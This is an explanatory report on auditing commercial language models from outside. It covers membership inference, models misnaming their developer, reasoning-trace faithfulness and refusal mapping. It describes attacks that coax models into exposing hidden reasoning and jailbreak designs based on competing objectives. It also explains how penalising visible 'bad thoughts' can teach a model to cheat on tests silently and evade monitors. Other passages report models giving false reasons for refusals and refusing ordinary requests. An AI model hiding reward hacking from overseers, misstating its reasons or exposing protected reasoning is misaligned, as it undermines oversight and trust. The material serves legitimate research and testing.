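The two studies tested different models with different kinds of requests, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the weakest result in the more optimistic study was also on a Claude model, and both studies used new texts written after the training texts. Text-only membership inference can help a tester decide which datasets to investigate further, but it is not reliable enough to justify accusing a company of using a particular article.

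Auditors can draw stronger conclusions when a service returns token probabilities as well as text. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a method that requires these probabilities and tests whether long documents or whole collections were in the training data. It combines evidence from separate passages, compares each document with similar ones known to be absent from the data, and lists the suspected training documents. The auditor can choose the expected share of documents listed in error. At 5%, a list of 100 should include about five that weren't in the training data, on average, provided that the comparison documents really are similar.

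### What a model says about its maker

It is much easier to ask a model who made it. Zheng and colleagues tested 41 models, and 11 of them (26.8%) named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one company. ByteDance's UI-TARS named Alibaba Cloud, and Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI".

The figure is approximate. The study's breakdown of the confused models includes one from Morph, although the list of 41 targets has no Morph model. The breakdown also omits Microsoft's Phi-4, which named OpenAI in response to one tactic but Microsoft in response to several others. Three models named the right developer after the researchers told them the service address in use, but those corrections mean little because such an address often contains the developer's name.

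The researchers' explanation, training on other models' outputs, is plausible because developers often use a stronger model's answers as examples in post-training, and some of those answers may name the stronger model's maker. But a model could make the same mistake for other reasons:

- The web contains many conversations with ChatGPT and articles about it. A model that learned from these pages may associate being a chatbot with OpenAI, even if its developer never deliberately used OpenAI's outputs.
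- The developer may have started from another company's weights. TNG's R1T Chimera, one of the confused models, descends from DeepSeek's models, so its claim to come from DeepSeek is partly true.
- The question may suggest an answer. StepFun's Step3 gave the right developer only when the researchers claimed authority.
- The service may have added a system prompt that gives the model another identity, or sent the request to a different model.

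Suppose half of the models trained on OpenAI's outputs name OpenAI as their maker, but so do a quarter of those that learned about ChatGPT only from the web. Naming OpenAI would then only double the odds that a model belongs to the first group rather than the second. Testers can get better evidence from traits that are harder to pick up from the web. For example, a model built on another company's weights will often have the same tokenizer, and so might fail on the same glitch tokens. One trained on another model's answers might repeat that model's unusual mistakes on unrelated subjects.

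A correct answer doesn't rule out any of these causes. A developer can use a small set of examples to train a model to name the right company, without changing much else it learned from other models' outputs.

### Which stage of training?

The evidence often shows that a model met something during training without showing when.

| Evidence | Tokenizer | Pre-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
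| Odd phrases in the vocabulary | Shows what was common in the text used to build it | Doesn't show whether the model learned from the same text | No evidence |
| Correct translation of a glitch token | No further evidence | Possible source | Possible source |
| A long recited passage | No evidence | Possible source | Possible source |
| Membership inference from text alone | No evidence | Works on open models, uncertain on commercial ones | Can't separate it from pre-training |
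| Membership inference with token probabilities | No evidence | Can detect documents | Can detect documents if the tester also has the model from before this stage |
| Wrong claims about the developer | No evidence | Possible source | Possible source |

The most direct way to tell which training stage used a text is to compare the model before and after each stage. In the auditing framework from Niu and colleagues, someone who suspects that a company fine-tuned a public model on their medical records can measure how well the original and fine-tuned versions predict those records. If only the fine-tuned version predicts them unusually well, the company probably used them for fine-tuning. Commercial developers rarely release the earlier version, so testers usually need the company to say when it used a text, as Askell did for the soul document.

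Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of training to detect from outside. It rewards some of the model's own outputs over others, so there may be no external document for the model to reproduce or for a tester to check. A tester may see the resulting habit, such as ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins, but be unable to identify the reward that produced it.

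## What do reasoning traces reveal, and how far can they be believed?

A reasoning trace may save testers work, because the model often writes out reasons in it before answering. If the shop's chatbot refuses to give a painkiller dose for a dog, its trace might include the shop's rule, a rule learned in training, or neither. How much this helps depends on whether the product shows the trace and whether the reasons in it led to the refusal.

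### Which products show their reasoning

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic returns raw traces from the models it hosts. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, other companies that host the downloadable gpt-oss models should return the raw trace by default, but OpenAI's own hosted models don't offer it. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini shows summaries.

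| Model | Raw trace | What a developer gets instead |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, downloaded | Yes | |
| OpenAI's hosted models | No | A summary on request and a count of reasoning tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier | No | A summary by default |
| Newer Claude models | No | Nothing by default, a summary on request |
| Gemini | No | A summary |

The table describes what developers get when their own programs call the models. Consumer apps may show less.

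According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a different model summarizes Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says the summaries keep the key ideas, but outsiders can't check this without the raw text. A tester reading a summary therefore has to trust both that the reasoning trace reflects what determined the answer and that the second model didn't leave out the important part.

A missing summary isn't good evidence that the model skipped its reasoning or that the company is hiding something. JD42's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, reported that one summary setting had stopped returning any text. The reply quoted OpenAI's guide, which says that different models support different settings. Claude can also skip reasoning on a simple request, which leaves nothing to summarise.

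Developers can still learn how long a hidden trace is. OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each reply, and that number can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If a refusal comes after 2,000 reasoning tokens, an input filter probably didn't block the message, because the model must have run. Developers can't tell from the count what the model wrote.

Hidden reasoning can also become part of the context for later messages. By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive their available reasoning from earlier turns as well as the visible conversation. A tester who tries to explain an answer late in a conversation from the visible chat alone may be missing thousands of tokens of the model's input.

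On several newer Claude models, Anthropic may refuse a request meant to make the model write out its internal reasoning in the answer. The refusal is labeled "reasoning_extraction", so the developer can see why the request failed, which is often unclear from an ordinary refusal.

### Teaching a model to reason about its rules

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes two stages of this training. First, the model learns from examples to recall the policy and apply it to a request. Then reinforcement learning rewards outputs that a judge model scores as safe.

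Because the model learns to recall the policy, its trace may include the name of a rule that isn't in the context. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-20b about equipping an illegal drug laboratory, the model labelled this "disallowed content" in its trace and cited a policy named "Illicit behavior". A tester could reasonably conclude that OpenAI's training material had a category with a similar name.

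The exact rule is less certain because the model has to reproduce it from its weights, as Claude did with the soul document. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss traces can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect its standard safety policies. A tester should at least check whether the same rule appears in separate runs and whether it matches anything in OpenAI's published rules.

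Even when a trace cites a real rule, that rule may not have caused the refusal. The model was trained to cite policies when it refuses, so it might refuse because a question contains an alarming word and then cite the closest policy. The trace would look much the same in both cases. To tell which happened, the tester can change the request so that the rule clearly no longer applies but the alarming word remains. If the model still refuses, the rule probably wasn't the whole reason.

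### What a tester can read in a trace

A tester can often see from a raw trace how the model classified a request. For example, the model might have mistaken a question about killing a stuck computer program for one about violence. The refusal alone wouldn't reveal this.

A trace may also show which of several conflicting instructions the model followed. Suppose a tester runs gpt-oss with the shop's system prompt, asks about the dog's painkiller and gets a refusal. If the trace refers to the developer's ban on medical advice, the shop's rule is the likely cause. If it refers to a safety policy and not to the shop, the refusal more likely comes from training. The tester can check by removing the shop's rule and asking again. But if a separate filter blocked the answer, the trace can't explain why.

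Some traces contain material that the answer leaves out. Lu and colleagues cite research in which traces exposed personal information that had been removed from the final answers. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how to hide mace from airport security. The model refuses in its answer, but its trace describes ways to do it, which the user could have read in a product that showed the raw trace.

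Wu and colleagues built a benchmark, also called TRACE, to measure how well guardrails detect such material. They gave 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese to four models. Three other models then labeled each prompt, trace and answer as safe or unsafe by majority vote. Of the 5,000 complete sets the researchers kept, 46% had unsafe traces and 45% had unsafe answers.

These two percentages can't show how often an unsafe trace came before a safe answer. It could have happened in anywhere from about 1% of cases, if nearly every unsafe trace led to an unsafe answer, to 46%, if none did. The percentages also aren't good estimates for commercial products, because two of the four models were versions whose weights other people had edited to remove refusals.

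The guardrail results are more useful to someone who has to sort through thousands of traces. Wu and colleagues tested 18 guardrail models and gave each an F1 score, which is high only if the guardrail catches most unsafe text and most of what it flags is unsafe. The average score was 76% for prompts, 71% for answers and 66% for traces. The best guardrail on traces, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 13.7% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the safe ones. If only 5% of a tester's traces were unsafe, about 78% of the traces this guardrail flagged would be false alarms.

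The guardrails did much worse when the prompt was encoded, for example with a simple letter-shifting cipher, and YuFeng-XGuard-8B's score on traces fell to 39%. The guardrails were also poor at pointing to the unsafe passage. The best of the three that explained their judgments scored 15% for overlap with the benchmark's evidence, so a person would still have to read the flagged traces.

### Influences that the trace leaves out

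To test whether a trace is faithful, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer. One way is to ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the trace mentions it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic studied such hints in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). As Lu and colleagues summarise the result, leading reasoning models often failed to mention hints that had influenced their answers. The quantity of interest is the disclosure rate,

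$$D = P(\text{trace mentions the hint} \mid \text{hint changed the answer}).$$

Suppose a model chooses option C on 20 of 100 questions without a hint, and on 60 when a hint points to C. The hint changed about 40 answers. If the model mentions the hint in 12 of the reasoning traces for those answers, the disclosure rate is 30%.

At that rate, a trace that mentions an influence is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. If the model also mentions a hint 2% of the time when it had no effect, a mention multiplies the odds that the hint mattered by 15, while the lack of a mention lowers them by only about 29%. A tester who finds no mention of the shop's rules in a trace therefore has little reason to conclude that the rules had no effect.

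Traces may be more informative about a model's plans than about small biases. A model can follow a hint without working anything out, but a long, complicated plan is probably harder to carry out without writing down some of the steps.

Other researchers have edited the trace to see whether the answer changes. Lu and colleagues cite two such studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which the edits didn't reliably affect the answer. In those cases, the model apparently didn't depend much on the reasoning it had written.

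### When training punishes a trace

Developers' attempts to improve traces can make them less informative. OpenAI found that when training directly penalises "bad thoughts" in a model's trace, the model can learn to hide them while still misbehaving.

Suppose a programming model can either solve a task honestly or cheat by tampering with the test. The model receives an average reward of 0.6 for honest attempts, because they sometimes fail, and always receives 1 for cheating. The developer then deducts 0.5 whenever the trace mentions cheating.

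| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 |
| Cheats and says so in the trace | 0.5 |
| Cheats without saying so | 1.0 |

The penalty for open cheating makes it earn less reward than honest work, as the developer intended. But silent cheating earns the most, so reinforcement learning will strengthen it if the model happens to try it. Before the penalty, a trace that didn't mention cheating was some evidence of honest work. Afterwards, dishonest runs may also have clean traces, so the tester learns very little from a clean trace.

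For this reason, OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the traces of the gpt-oss models. This seems to conflict somewhat with deliberative alignment, whose first stage teaches the model how to reason about policies. OpenAI presumably means that it didn't reward or penalise the model for what the trace contained. But some of the policy language in these traces is probably a learned style.

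Rewards for good answers might also change the trace indirectly, since the same weights produce both. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of either kind of pressure a commercial model's developer applied. A model that never writes anything alarming in its trace may be well behaved, or it may have learned not to write such things down.

### Does the trace decide whether the model refuses?

There is good evidence that what a model writes in its trace affects whether it refuses. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five traces for each prompt and five answers from each trace. An automatic grader scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full and specific compliance).

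They then compared how much the scores varied for a prompt with how much they varied once the trace was fixed. Let $\mathrm{SD}_p$ be the standard deviation of all the scores for prompt $p$, and $\mathrm{SD}_{p,t}$ the standard deviation of the scores that follow its trace $t$. The two quantities are

$$V_{\text{prompt}} = \text{mean}_p(\mathrm{SD}_p) \quad\text{and}\quad V_{\text{trace}} = \text{mean}_p\big(\text{mean}_t(\mathrm{SD}_{p,t})\big).$$

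The second averages over each prompt's traces first, then over the prompts. If the model always refuses after one trace and always complies after another, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the prompt but zero for each trace.

Fixing the trace substantially reduced the variation on all four models. On gpt-oss-20b the average variation fell to 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined whether the model refused, partly because a trace often ends by stating the decision. A tester who can read the whole trace can usually predict the answer, but can't tell from this which part of the trace mattered.

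To test how early a trace settles the outcome, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept its first sentence and had the model rewrite the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. They tested two models, each on 32 prompts where different traces had led to different outcomes. With gpt-oss-20b, the outcome became clearer gradually as they kept more sentences. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, the first sentence often settled the outcome.

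Small changes to that sentence could have large effects. For one prompt about identity theft, the researchers tried five opening sentences with nearly the same meaning, and the average score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98. The model always refused after an opening that described the question as something a person had asked it, and nearly always complied after one that treated the question as its own puzzle, although another opening of the second kind scored only 0.18. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model trained on outputs from the same larger model.

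A person reading one of these traces would probably look for the cause of the refusal in the later sentences about law or harm, but the outcome was mostly settled before those sentences. A trace can therefore cause a refusal even when the reasons given in it have little effect on the outcome.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked at the models' internal states instead of the text. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the list of numbers $h_j$ inside the model at token $j$ and estimates the probability that the model will refuse:

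$$P(\text{refusal} \mid h_j) = \sigma(W^\top h_j + b).$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's learned values. The probe was more than 95% accurate on held-out examples.

In several models that often complied with harmful requests, the estimated probability of refusal rose during the trace and stayed high, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, in the fixed text that closes the trace before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that refused more reliably, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and made the models answer directly, the drop was smaller and the models refused more often.

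Yin and colleagues interpret the high probability as an intention to refuse that the model then suppresses. However, the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers from ordinary conversations, so it may partly respond to harmful subject matter. In that case, the models detected throughout that the request was harmful, but may never have been about to refuse.

There is stronger evidence that something at this point affects the outcome. The researchers traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the separate units through which a model draws on earlier tokens. When they disabled about 3% of the heads, the share of attacks that succeeded fell below 10%. Disabling the heads changed what the models did, whereas the probe only measures their internal activity.

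Both studies included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and their findings seem to conflict. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the first sentence often determines whether the model complies, while Yin and colleagues found that the internal signal changes only at the end. Both could be right if the probe mostly detects recognition of harm, because the model could recognise a harmful request throughout even if its opening words had already made compliance likely. The studies also used different prompts, and Yamaguchi and colleagues chose ones on which the model was inconsistent.

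### Recovering a hidden trace

When a product hides a model's reasoning, the trace is usually still in the model's context as it writes its answer. In principle, the model could copy the trace into the answer, as it can with its system prompt. Lu and colleagues tested this with worked examples, written with the help of a second model, that included the reasoning in the visible answer. A model shown these examples tended to follow the same pattern when given a new question.

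Testers cannot easily tell whether the visible text is the hidden reasoning or a new explanation that sounds like it. Lu and colleagues used open-weight models so they could record everything, and compared three traces for each question. The normal trace is what the model writes when nobody attacks it. The altered trace is the hidden reasoning during the attack, and the exposed trace is the reasoning in the visible answer.

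They measured how similar two traces were with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. In its usual form, if that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

Identical texts score 1. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B on 500 questions, along with two baselines in which the model was simply asked for its reasoning. In the baseline columns, "altered" means the hidden trace from that run.

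| Traces compared | Attack | Asked to repeat its reasoning | Asked to reason step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered and exposed | 0.482 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Normal and exposed | 0.288 | 0.162 | 0.158 |
| Normal and altered | 0.263 | 0.379 | 0.333 |

The attack produced visible text much closer to the hidden reasoning than either baseline did. But it also changed that reasoning, making the trace less like the normal one than the baseline traces were. The model's answers matched the reference answers 33.8% of the time under attack, compared with 38.6% when it was asked to repeat itself. Someone who used the exposed text to learn how the model normally decides would partly be studying the effects of the attack.

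Results on newer Qwen models show why the third trace is needed. On Qwen3.6-27B, the exposed trace had an overlap of 0.621 with the altered trace but only 0.158 with the normal one. A tester could have recovered much of what the model wrote during the attack and still learned little about how it usually reasons.

### Copy or new solution?

Two correct solutions to the same maths problem will share many words, so some overlap is expected even without copying. Lu and colleagues checked for this by running the attack several times on each question. If the model copies its hidden trace, the exposed text should be much closer to the trace from its own run than to traces from other runs. On Qwen3-14B, the score was 0.197 for the same run and 0.181 for other runs, a very small difference.

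The exposed text was closest to its own hidden trace in about a third of cases. That would be no better than chance with three runs per question, but well above chance with ten, and Lu and colleagues say only that there were "multiple" runs. They also don't explain why the overlap was 0.197 here, when their other measurements of the attack on the same model range from 0.48 to 0.73. The published example looks like copying, with long passages identical in both traces. The results suggest that the model sometimes copies, but it is unclear how often.

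The second test was whether exposed traces are useful for training another model. The researchers used traces from Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to train a smaller model, then tested it on mathematics and programming. Averaging their results over both sources and five benchmarks gives these scores:

| What the smaller model trained on | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 26.0 |
| Final answers only | 15.0 |
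| Summaries of the traces | 25.6 |
| Exposed traces with correct answers | 31.5 |
| Real hidden traces | 32.6 |

Lu and colleagues report that exposed traces gave 96.7% of the performance of real ones, but this figure includes what the smaller model could already do before the experiment. Exposed traces gave about 84% of the improvement that real traces gave, or 68% when the researchers included traces with wrong answers. Exposed traces did better than real ones on one set of maths problems, but clearly worse on questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

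Good training results don't show whether the model copied its hidden reasoning, because a student model could learn just as much from a newly written solution. Whether the reasoning was copied matters more to a tester who wants to know why a model gave an answer than to a competitor who wants training data.

### What the study shows about commercial products

The main experiments used Qwen3 models running on the researchers' own machines. A system prompt told the model to keep its reasoning separate from its answer, and the researchers treated the reasoning as hidden. A commercial service can add protections that this setup lacked, such as refusing requests for internal reasoning, as Anthropic does.

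The attack's success also varied widely across other open-weight models. The overlap between altered and exposed traces was about 0.86 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only 0.255 on gpt-oss-20b. A tester therefore couldn't assume from the Qwen3 results that the attack would work on another company's model.

The researchers tried one commercial model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and got visible reasoning in the expected form in 94% of replies. A model trained on this text scored higher on all five benchmarks, rising from 41.0% to 56.6% on the engineering exam. Google doesn't release Gemini's hidden traces, so the researchers couldn't compare the text with them. Gemini may have copied its hidden reasoning, paraphrased it, or written a new explanation because the examples called for one.

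## How can refusal behaviour be mapped from outside?

Most commercial products hide the model's raw reasoning, so testers usually have to study refusals by sending many requests and comparing the replies. The form of a refusal is a useful first clue to whether it came from the model or from a filter around it, because the two often decline in different ways.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sorted refusals into three types. They assume that errors and preset messages come from filters, and that refusals the model generates come from post-training.

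| Type | What the tester sees | Likely source | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error refusal | An error message and no reply | A filter | A technical fault or a usage limit |
| Canned refusal | The same message in response to different questions | A filter that replaces the answer | A stock phrase the model learned in training |
| Generated refusal | A refusal whose wording varies | Post-training | The operator's instructions, or a model that lacks the information |

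Noels and colleagues treated a refusal as preset if exactly the same text appeared in at least a set number of responses. If the shop's chatbot sent the same two sentences to someone asking about a dog's painkiller and someone asking for a neighbour's address, a tester would suspect that the reply was preset.

Exact repetition is weaker evidence of a preset message when the message is short. Suppose a model writes its own refusals and picks its usual next token 98% of the time. A 10-token refusal would come out in its usual wording about 82% of the time, but a 100-token refusal only about 13% of the time. Some models also have stock refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals and often followed a template. A tester can check by asking for the answer in French, because a model will probably refuse in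 French, while a preset message may well stay in English.

Testers also need to read error messages closely. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) found in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that DeepSeek's service labelled some blocked requests as invalid, although they were correctly formatted. Only the accompanying text, "Content Exists Risk", showed the real reason.

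A tester can sometimes examine a filter separately from the model. OpenAI offers its moderation filter as a separate service, so Dai and colleagues could send the same Wikipedia pages to the filter and to the models. On topics sensitive in China, the filter flagged 5.2% of pages and GPT-5 refused 0.4%. ChatGPT appears to combine the two, so a user would have seen only the joint result. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) report in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they approximated the filters of three commercial systems from the filters' decisions.

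### Who refused to discuss whom

Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, which gave 156,486 responses. Another model compared each response with the person's Wikipedia page and labelled it a match, a mismatch or a refusal. About 3.3% were refusals, and 8.8% described the wrong person or contained made-up information.

The types of refusal differed by company. Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, gave canned refusals, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely did. All the models sometimes wrote their own refusals, most often YandexGPT, Alibaba's Qwen and the French model Mistral.

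Several models refused most often when asked about people from their own country: the Russian models about people born in Russia, DeepSeek and Qwen about people born in China, and Gemini, with its default filters on, about people from the United States and other developed countries. The Russian models also had very high refusal rates when the question was in Russian. These patterns could reflect policies designed for a domestic audience, although the researchers say an outside audit often can't establish intent.

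Some of the generated refusals were replies that the model had no information about the person, which may have been true. A tester could help rule this out by including equally obscure people from other countries. If a model describes minor Brazilian officials in detail but replies that it has no information about a minor Russian one, lack of information is a less convincing explanation.

The audit also included Gemini with its adjustable filters switched off. Comparing the two settings would in principle isolate the filters' effect, but the researchers list a different version of Gemini for each, so part of the difference may come from the model. The audited models mostly date from 2024, and the companies have since replaced them. The rates are therefore out of date, but the method is still useful.

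A model can also avoid a subject without refusing. Noels and colleagues looked for facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned about a person, then checked which models left them out. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out many of these facts. The evidence is thin, because only 9 of the 57 Chinese figures had an alleged crime that enough models mentioned in English. Wenxiaoyan's answers were also shorter on average, so they had less room for any fact.

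### Judging the answer instead of the request

Developers long trained models to either answer fully or refuse, based on the request. In the OpenAI paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same hazardous technical details. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering question but refused the one that was slightly more open about its aim.

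OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, called safe completion, which judges what the model writes. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply then earns the reward

$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is how helpful the reply is and $s$ is how well it follows the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. The helpfulness score gives credit for useful alternatives as well as for doing what the user asked.

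Suppose the model can give full details that clearly break the policy ($h = 1$, $s = 0$), refuse in one sentence ($h = 0.1$, $s = 1$), or give a general explanation ($h = 0.6$, $s = 1$). The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training makes the general explanation more likely. For the painkiller question, a model trained this way might explain that some human painkillers are poisonous to dogs and recommend calling a vet, without giving a dose.

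Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with an unclear purpose and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Human reviewers compared 2,000 pairs of replies and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model's in 30%. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, but the reviewers didn't see its safety policy or know which model had written which reply.

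Under this method, OpenAI's policy still tells the model to decline when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed. A tester who gets different answers to two requests for the same facts therefore hasn't necessarily found a failure.

### What counts as a refusal?

Different coders could count a reply that withholds the dose but explains the danger as a refusal or as an answer. Li and colleagues therefore record separately whether the reply did all, part or none of what the user asked, the reason given if it did none, and how the refusal was worded. When judging how much of the request was fulfilled, they ignore any statements in the reply about whether it is complying, because a reply can contain a refusal and then answer anyway.

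Each of 16 models received 200 harmful prompts. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partly in 4% and did not comply in 77%. The other 2% were errors from safety filters.

The 4% figure understates how much the models helped. About 39% of the non-compliant replies offered real help of another kind, such as safer information or resources. A yes-or-no count would treat these replies the same as a bare "no". Non-compliance also varied widely by subject, with 95% on violent crime but only 47% on specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. The researchers chose prompts that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, so none of these rates measures how often people meet refusals in ordinary use.

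The stated reasons were mostly ethical:

| Reason given in the refusal | Share |
|---|---|
| The request is harmful, illegal or wrong | 70% |
| No reason | 23% |
| The model's rules or policies forbid it | 6% |
| The model lacks the ability | 1% |

The reason a model gives for refusing may not be the real one. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4.1 cited length in 69.8% of its refusals. It gave this reason for the article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. When the researchers shortened texts that it had called too long, it sometimes still refused and cited length again. The models also cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows anyone to republish its text with attribution.

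Automatic counts of refusals can be wrong when models change their wording. In early 2024, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 they did so in only 0% to 4%. A program that searched for "I'm sorry" would have recorded a large fall in refusals even if the models had declined just as often. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of refusal phrases when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1.

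Li and colleagues used another model to classify the replies. On 100 examples, its judgements of whether the reply had complied matched people's 95 times. It was less reliable at recognising useful alternatives, with 83% agreement, and it refused to classify 0.5% of the replies.

### Two reasons refusal training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for the failures of safety training. Zheng and colleagues later used these explanations to sort their tactics for extracting system prompts.

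A model has competing objectives when it has learned goals that can conflict, such as following instructions and being careful. For example, a chatbot might have learned to respect requests about length and to add a warning to advice about medicines. If a customer asks for a one-word answer on whether two common medicines are safe together, the chatbot can't keep to one word and also include the warning, so its reply depends on which habit is stronger.

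Mismatched generalisation means that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Suppose the shop uses only English conversations to train its chatbot never to promise a delivery date. The model also learned Welsh in pre-training. The chatbot might still promise a date to a customer who writes in Welsh, because the restriction did not carry over to that language.

Wei and colleagues used the two explanations to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. At least one attack succeeded on each of 32 requests drawn from the companies' own red-teaming. These successes alone don't confirm the explanations, because an attack can work for a different reason from the one that inspired it. Stronger evidence is that two of the attacks stopped working on GPT-4 when the researchers removed the part meant to create a conflict between objectives.

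Later research includes cases where nobody was attacking the model. *MortalMATH* (2026) found that reasoning models kept solving a maths problem while the user described an emergency, whereas a Llama model stopped. The paper suggests that training rewards correct solutions and almost never rewards leaving a solvable problem unsolved. This explanation is consistent with competing objectives, but it remains a hypothesis because the models differ in many other ways.

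Safe-completion training should reduce the conflict between being helpful and following the policy, because a reply that clearly breaks the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is. It might not remove conflicts between the policy and habits the model learned elsewhere, such as keeping to a requested format.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports attack results that support mismatched generalisation. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) provides related evidence that doesn't come from attacks. In its experiments, systems learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in drone navigation and in an office task for language models. The drone systems imitated both teachers equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behaviour carried over to new tasks considerably less well than the unsafe behaviour.

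*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps both explanations but tries to make them more precise by defining them in terms of the kinds of language each stage of training covered. Outside testers rarely know this. For example, they can show that a model is less careful in Welsh than in English, but usually can't check how much Welsh its safety training included.

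### A refusal direction inside open models

Researchers with a model's weights can look for the mechanism that produces refusals. As Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, recount, a 2024 study found that a single direction in a model's internal states controlled whether it refused. To find such a direction, Zhong and Li recorded the list of numbers $h$ inside a model at the last token of 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. They then calculated

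$$\hat r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert},$$

where each $\bar h$ is an average. The result points from the typical state for a harmless prompt towards the typical state for a harmful one.

This calculation compares types of prompt, so the direction may partly represent harmfulness instead of refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that open-weight models represent the two separately. At the end of the user's text, the models' internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. This adds to the doubt that the refusal cliff Yin and colleagues found reflects a plan to refuse. Other research has found that refusal depends on several directions.

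Zhong and Li tested whether refusal also depends on the character the model adopts. They found a direction for a compliant persona and added it to the internal states of two models while they answered 313 harmful prompts. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Change to the model | Refused | Complied | Incoherent or only partly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Compliant persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
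| The same, with that direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% |
| The same, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% |

The last two rows are good evidence that the persona direction itself suppressed the refusals. Zhong and Li emphasise a higher figure, 96.8%, from removing the direction at layer 20. They had just added it at the same layer, so removing it mostly cancelled their own change and is weak evidence about how refusal works. More than half of the altered model's replies were neither refusals nor real compliance, so the change also damaged the model in other ways. The effect was smaller in Qwen2.5-7B, where refusals fell from 69.0% to 31.9%.

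These results may not hold for commercial products. Both models are small, and Zhong and Li warn that larger models and reasoning models may behave differently. A model trained with safe completion chooses between several kinds of reply, so a single switch between refusing and complying may describe it less well. In a commercial product, a refusal may also come from a filter rather than the model.

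The persona result suggests a check that testers can run from outside if they can write their own system prompt. They can send the same requests to a model playing a formal librarian and to one playing a cheerful shop assistant, then compare how often each refuses.

### Matched requests and repeated samples

This kind of comparison is most informative when the requests differ in only one factor. To learn whether the shop's chatbot treats medical questions about pets differently, a tester could ask for the usual dose of the same painkiller for a dog and for an adult. Both questions should have the same length, tone and stated purpose. If the question about the dog is also more urgent and the chatbot refuses to answer it, the tester can't tell whether the animal or the urgency caused the refusal.

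Testers also need to ask each question several times, because the model may refuse it only some of the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and measured how often their decisions changed between runs with the same randomness setting. The average rate rose from 7.8% at the lowest setting to 19.4% at the highest. A single try matched the result of repeated sampling 92.5% of the time.

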